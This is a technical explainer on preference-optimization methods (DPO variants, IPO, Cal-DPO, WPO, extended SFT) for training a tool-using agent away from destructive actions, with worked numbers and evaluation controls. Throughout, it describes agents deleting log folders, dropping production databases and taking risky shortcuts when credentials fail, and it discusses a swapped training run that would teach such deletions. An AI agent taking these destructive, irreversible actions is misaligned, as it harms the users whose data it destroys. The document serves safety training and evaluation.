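For the database pair, though, the gate would probably stay open. It responds to typical token probabilities, while the command's log-probability of −30 is a total over 40 tokens. The table gives the gate's initial value for several ways of reaching that total:

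| Rejected call at −30 nats | Gate from the mean | Gate from the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, evenly improbable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 tokens, one at −27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 tokens, six at −5 and the rest almost certain | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 2 tokens at −15 each | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Neither version detects a rare decision that depends on a single token. The first version's gate is only half closed when the 40-token command reaches −92 nats, well after ordinary DPO has saturated at −76. The second version's gate never falls below 0.44 at the default settings. A gate based on the least probable token would catch the rare decision, but it would also close on many ordinary responses that contain one surprising word.

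Bounded-DPO, proposed by Cho and colleagues, measures something more useful here, which is how far the rejected response has already fallen. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \rho\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

With ρ at 0.5, the value that worked best in the paper's tests, the mixture is always at least half the reference probability. Driving the command's probability to zero therefore adds at most 0.69 nats to the margin and lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.66. The loss can fall further only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

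The push on the rejected response is multiplied by an extra factor of $\sigma(\Delta_r)$, which starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.01 once the response's log-probability has fallen by 4.6 nats. That is a tenth of the fall that saturates ordinary DPO. Training against the command would mostly stop once its log-probability was near −35. If the rejected response were the near miss, the same fall would cut its probability from 5% to 0.05%, so the extra factor removes little of the useful training.

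Cho and colleagues also prove a lower limit for the chosen response. If a pair's loss is no higher than at the start, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r)} \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_\theta(y_c) \ge (1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)$$

With ρ at 0.5, the chosen response keeps at least half its initial probability. In a real dataset, training on one pair can raise the loss of another, so some chosen responses may still fall below half. The loss is also lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1, which brings back the risk of recitation.

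Bounded-DPO did best in their benchmark comparison. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The gains are small, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the advantage over DPO at 7 billion parameters is about eight prompts.

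*DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies every rejected log-ratio by the same factor, regardless of the response's probability. It reports that raising the chosen response's probability reduces the margin.

A finer approach gives each token of the rejected response its own weight. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response in its pair and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. A token gets a smaller weight if the directions are similar, because lowering its probability would interfere with something the model should keep. In the database pair, this could protect the JSON punctuation and the tool's name while keeping more of the weight on DROP.

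The protection is partial. A token with similarity score $a_t$ gets weight $\sigma(-a_t/\max|a|)$, which always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so a harmful token can get at most 2.7 times the weight of a harmless one.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. Its average over 11 benchmarks was 41.0 with DPO and 42.0 with their weights. When they lowered β to 0.002, ordinary DPO lost almost all its performance, while the weighted version rose to 47.8. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the result depended on how the weights were distributed across tokens as well as on the weaker overall training signal. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 for a training run. The benchmarks covered general abilities and didn't measure whether a model became safer.

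### Giving the margin a target

IPO, the loss from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, penalizes any departure from a fixed margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. If the chosen response's log-probability doesn't change, the command's falls from −30 to −35 and training on the pair stops. The same 5-nat drop would remove most of a near miss's probability. A low β removes this advantage, because at 0.01 the target is 50 nats and the command's log-probability would fall to −80.

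IPO's target applies only to the difference between the two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two responses but not how far either moves from the reference model. If the question about backups loses 20 nats and the command loses 25, the IPO loss is zero. This helps explain why Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

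*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes another limit. IPO adds its target margin to the reference model's existing gap between the two responses, so if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that margin, the trained model still favors it at zero loss. The database pair doesn't have this problem because the reference model already favors the chosen response.

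Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m) + \left(\Delta_c - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta_r + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Now the chosen response should gain 5 nats and the command should lose 5. In a run on UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses fell below its starting value under DPO but rose and stayed above it under Cal-DPO.

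A gain of 5 nats multiplies a probability by 148. A long response that the agent writes once in 10,000 runs can gain that much, but a short question it already asks in 5% of runs can't. If a developer samples the chosen responses from the agent, the average log-ratio over fresh samples can't exceed zero, so training could meet the target only by memorizing the samples in the dataset. Cal-DPO is therefore a better fit for chosen responses that the agent rarely writes.

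The squared term for the rejected response can also raise that response's probability. If training on other pairs had lowered the command's log-probability to −60, Cal-DPO would push it back up to about −35. The command's probability would still be negligible, but some of the training would go toward making the agent more likely to drop a database.

### Making the rejected response more likely first

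Ren and Sutherland leave the loss alone and change the starting model. Their method, often called extended SFT, is the fine-tuning on both responses before DPO that reduced squeezing in their experiments. To see whether it also improved the answers, they compared them with those of a model that had been fine-tuned only on the chosen responses before the same DPO training. The table shows how often each judge preferred extended SFT:

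| DPO epochs | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extended model was slightly worse, as one would expect after training on rejected answers. After DPO, it was better according to both judges, although the advantage was much smaller with Claude as the judge.

Ren and Sutherland note that in many cases both responses are reasonably good, so teaching the model both does little harm. Teaching it a command that drops the production database would be harmful. If fine-tuning raised the command's log-probability from −30 to −3, the agent would issue it in 5% of such requests, as often as it now deletes the log folder.

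DPO could then lower this exact string by 46 nats, to −49. But the fine-tuning may also have made other destructive commands more likely, such as erasing the data directory, and the pair doesn't directly lower their probability. The reference model would now be an agent that drops databases, and β is meant to keep the policy close to it. If the DPO run ended early, or someone deployed the wrong checkpoint, the developer would have created the danger the pair was supposed to prevent.

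A less dangerous version would make only the wording more familiar, by fine-tuning the model on harmless calls, such as listing the tables, written in the same style as the destructive one. This should reduce the part of the squeezing that comes from unfamiliar wording while keeping attempts to drop a database rare. The developer would need to test this, because familiar wording could also make the destructive call more likely.

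Zhang and colleagues also prepare the model before DPO, with a supervised stage whose formula penalizes rejected responses for becoming too probable but not for becoming too improbable. They say this stage keeps rejected responses from being suppressed too far, but the formula does the reverse.

### Seven methods on a small model

Mouiche and Bahi compared several of these methods on Pythia-410M, which they trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table gives average changes in nats:

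| Method | Chosen responses | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.2 | 8.9 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | 14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +1.2 | 8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.3 | 8.9 | −3.9 |

The methods with the largest margins also did the most damage to unrelated responses. IPO and Cal-DPO are much simpler than Gate-DPO but achieved most of its improvement, which suggests that much of the damage comes from letting the margin grow without limit.

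In this comparison, extended SFT didn't protect the chosen responses from displacement at all. This is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's favorable win rates, because a model can write better answers while the exact chosen strings become less probable. They claimed that extended SFT reduces squeezing as well as improving answers, and the comparison is consistent with that, since unrelated responses lost about a quarter less probability with extended SFT than with DPO alone.

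The smaller differences in the table mean little. In another test with the same model, dataset and training budget, Mouiche and Bahi found that DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 4.8 nats, while Gate-DPO with the mean raised it by 3.5. These results differ from those in the table by more than Gate-DPO differs from Cal-DPO.

The comparison also doesn't show why the gate works. The gate mixes in SFT, but there was no run of DPO with an SFT term. The gate averaged about 0.6 to 0.7, so a run with a constant factor of 0.65 on every rejected response would show whether singling out improbable ones helps. DPO-Shift applies a constant factor in this way, and its small effect would fit a factor close to 1.

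DPO may lower the log-probability of chosen responses less in larger models. On the same dataset, it lowered this log-probability by only 0.06 nats for LLaMA-7B, though by 6.2 nats for Qwen1.5-7B. Gate-DPO raised it in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried.

The evidence that the gate produces better answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts, twice per comparison, and preferred the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of cases. Sixty verdicts can't produce either of those percentages, so the calculation or the description probably contains an error. In one example, the ordinary DPO model described the sea as "flat" more than 50 times in a row, and the judge still preferred that answer.

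None of these tests involved an action. An agent's probabilities for chosen and unrelated text could stay almost the same during training while the agent kept deleting the log folder in 5% of runs.

### Weighting pairs by what the agent does

Other methods leave each pair's loss alone and change how much the pair counts. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from the idea that a pair should count as often as the current policy would produce both of its responses:

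$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = w(y_c)\,w(y_r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}, \qquad w(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Under this rule, the database command would contribute a factor of $10^{-13}$, which would effectively remove the pair from the dataset. A near miss with a single wording would contribute a factor of 0.05.

These weights vary too much for practical training, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The 40-token command then gets a weight of 0.47. A 30-token near miss at −3 nats gets 0.90, about twice the command's weight, whereas the original rule would have given it about 500 billion times the command's weight. Their default version also corrects for how confident the model is at each position, but this changes little when a single token makes the command improbable. In practice, WPO would therefore keep training on the database pair at roughly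 half strength.

The method did improve chat models trained on off-policy pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.2% with DPO to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B model. Zhou and colleagues also found that on-policy data matters more for the rejected response than for the chosen one. In the database pair, only the chosen response is on-policy, which is the reverse of what this finding favors.

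*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that a proper correction has to divide the policy's probability by the probability under whatever produced the data, but it still found that WPO consistently outperformed DPO. This division makes no practical difference for the database command. The developer typed the command on purpose, so the denominator is close to 1 and the proper weight is still about $10^{-13}$.

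Weighting doesn't prevent displacement either. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO keeps DPO's relative margin, which can grow while both responses lose probability.

### The ideal source of rejected responses

If a developer knew exactly how the agent should behave after training, which rejected responses would get it there? Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive an answer for the case where the chosen responses come from the reference model. For a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected responses should come from

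$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Solving the DPO policy formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* for the rejected side shows that a response should appear among the rejected ones somewhat more often than the reference model writes it if the goal is to make it rarer. The derivation assumes the dataset is large enough to cover every possible response, and Won and colleagues confirmed the result on synthetic distributions.

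Suppose the agent should delete the log folder in 0.1% of runs instead of 5%. The ratio in brackets is 50, and raising it to the power β = 0.1 gives about 1.5. After rescaling, the agent should delete the log folder in about 7% of the rejected responses, compared with 5% of the chosen ones. This small difference is enough because a low β amplifies it.

By the formula, the database command should make up only about one in 2 trillion rejected responses if its target probability is $10^{-20}$. A dataset in which 1% of the rejected responses are this command would be ideal only if the target probability were about $10^{-123}$, which is lower than any developer needs.

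The formula is more useful as a standard for judging pairs than as a method for producing them, since anyone who could sample from the target policy would not need DPO. It also settles an old disagreement about whether the two responses should differ as much or as little as possible. On this account, the choice of pairs should depend on how often each behavior occurs now and how often it should occur, not on how much the responses differ.

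### Replacing the catastrophe with a near miss

The most direct change is to run the agent on a simulated server and use its own careless actions as the rejected responses. If the agent deletes the log folder in 5% of runs, collecting 200 deletions takes about 4,000 runs. The chosen response can be a careful action from the same point in the run, as in *SafeBranch*.

The example with one token per action shows how much the choice of rejected response could matter. The agent there either asks first or does something careless, which means deleting the log folder in an ordinary request and taking a risky shortcut when its credentials fail. The table gives the rate of the careless action after one training step of size 1 in each situation:

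| Training step | Ordinary request | Failed credentials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| SFT on asking | 4.5% | 31% |
| Asking chosen over dropping the database | 1.9% | 36% |
| Asking chosen over the careless action | 0.7% | 17% |

The near-miss pair does best in both situations because it directly lowers the probability of the careless action. The database pair beats SFT on the ordinary request only because squeezing happens to favor asking. When the shortcut is the most common action, lowering the probability of the database command favors the shortcut, and the pair does worse than SFT alone. Longer responses and shared parameters would change these numbers, but the comparison shows how a catastrophic rejected response can cancel part of the benefit of training on the chosen response.

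Near-miss pairs make displacement more likely because their two responses resemble each other more than those in the database pair do. A developer could filter the near-miss pairs by CHES score or use Bounded-DPO. The training data should also include pairs in which the user asks for a deletion and the agent rightly carries it out. Otherwise, the agent may learn to avoid deleting anything.

A near miss can be a serious mistake, as the PocketOS deletion showed. A developer can recreate such situations in simulation, with mismatched credentials, misleading volume names or a token with too many permissions. Any destructive call the agent makes there is a serious, on-policy mistake that the developer didn't have to invent.

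After a successful round of training, near misses become rarer too. At a rate of 0.5%, collecting another 200 would take 40,000 runs. The developer can then look for situations where the agent is still careless, which is probably a better use of the runs than repeating the old situations.

### Telling a useful pair from an idle one

The loss and the margin look good whether or not the agent has learned anything, so a developer needs other measurements. Ren and Sutherland checked their probe responses after every 25 training updates. A developer of tool-using agents could do the same with five types of response:

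- the chosen responses
- the greedy response
- unrelated tool calls from the agent's ordinary work
- deletions that a user asked for
- near misses from earlier runs

An idle pair lowers the probability of the rejected command and leaves all five measured probabilities almost unchanged. If the greedy response becomes more likely while unrelated calls become less likely, the pair is squeezing the distribution. A drop in the chosen response's probability alone is ambiguous because other careful answers may have become more likely. The most promising sign is that the near misses become less likely while the probability of the requested deletions holds steady. Zhang and colleagues use similar measurements on held-out data to decide when to stop training.

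The developer then has to confirm the result with near-miss rates. For a quick first estimate, the developer can use saved runs that stop just before the agent either asks or starts the deletion call. The model's next-token probabilities give the rate at that point without any sampling, so the developer can detect small changes with far fewer runs. But the agent may have found another way to delete the folder, so the developer still has to run the agent before and after training and count what happens to the files.

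Two control runs can show where an improvement came from. The first applies SFT to the chosen responses alone, with the same number of updates. If near misses fall just as much in that run, the rejected responses contributed nothing. The second swaps the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, as Geng and colleagues did in their chat experiments. If near misses fall in both the normal and the swapped run, the direction of the preference can't be the reason, and the agent may just have stopped using its tools.

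Swapping the database pair trains an agent to drop databases, so the developer should do this run in a sandbox with simulated tools and delete the weights afterwards. A rise in near misses after the swap is weak evidence by itself. In the one-token example, the swapped pair raises log folder deletions from 5% to 12.5% just because it makes asking less likely.

The developer can test whether training taught the agent to check before it destroys something, or whether squeezing explains the change, by measuring near misses in situations outside the training data. Squeezing should reduce near misses where the agent usually asks and increase them where it usually takes the shortcut. If the agent has learned to check, near misses should fall in both kinds of situation.
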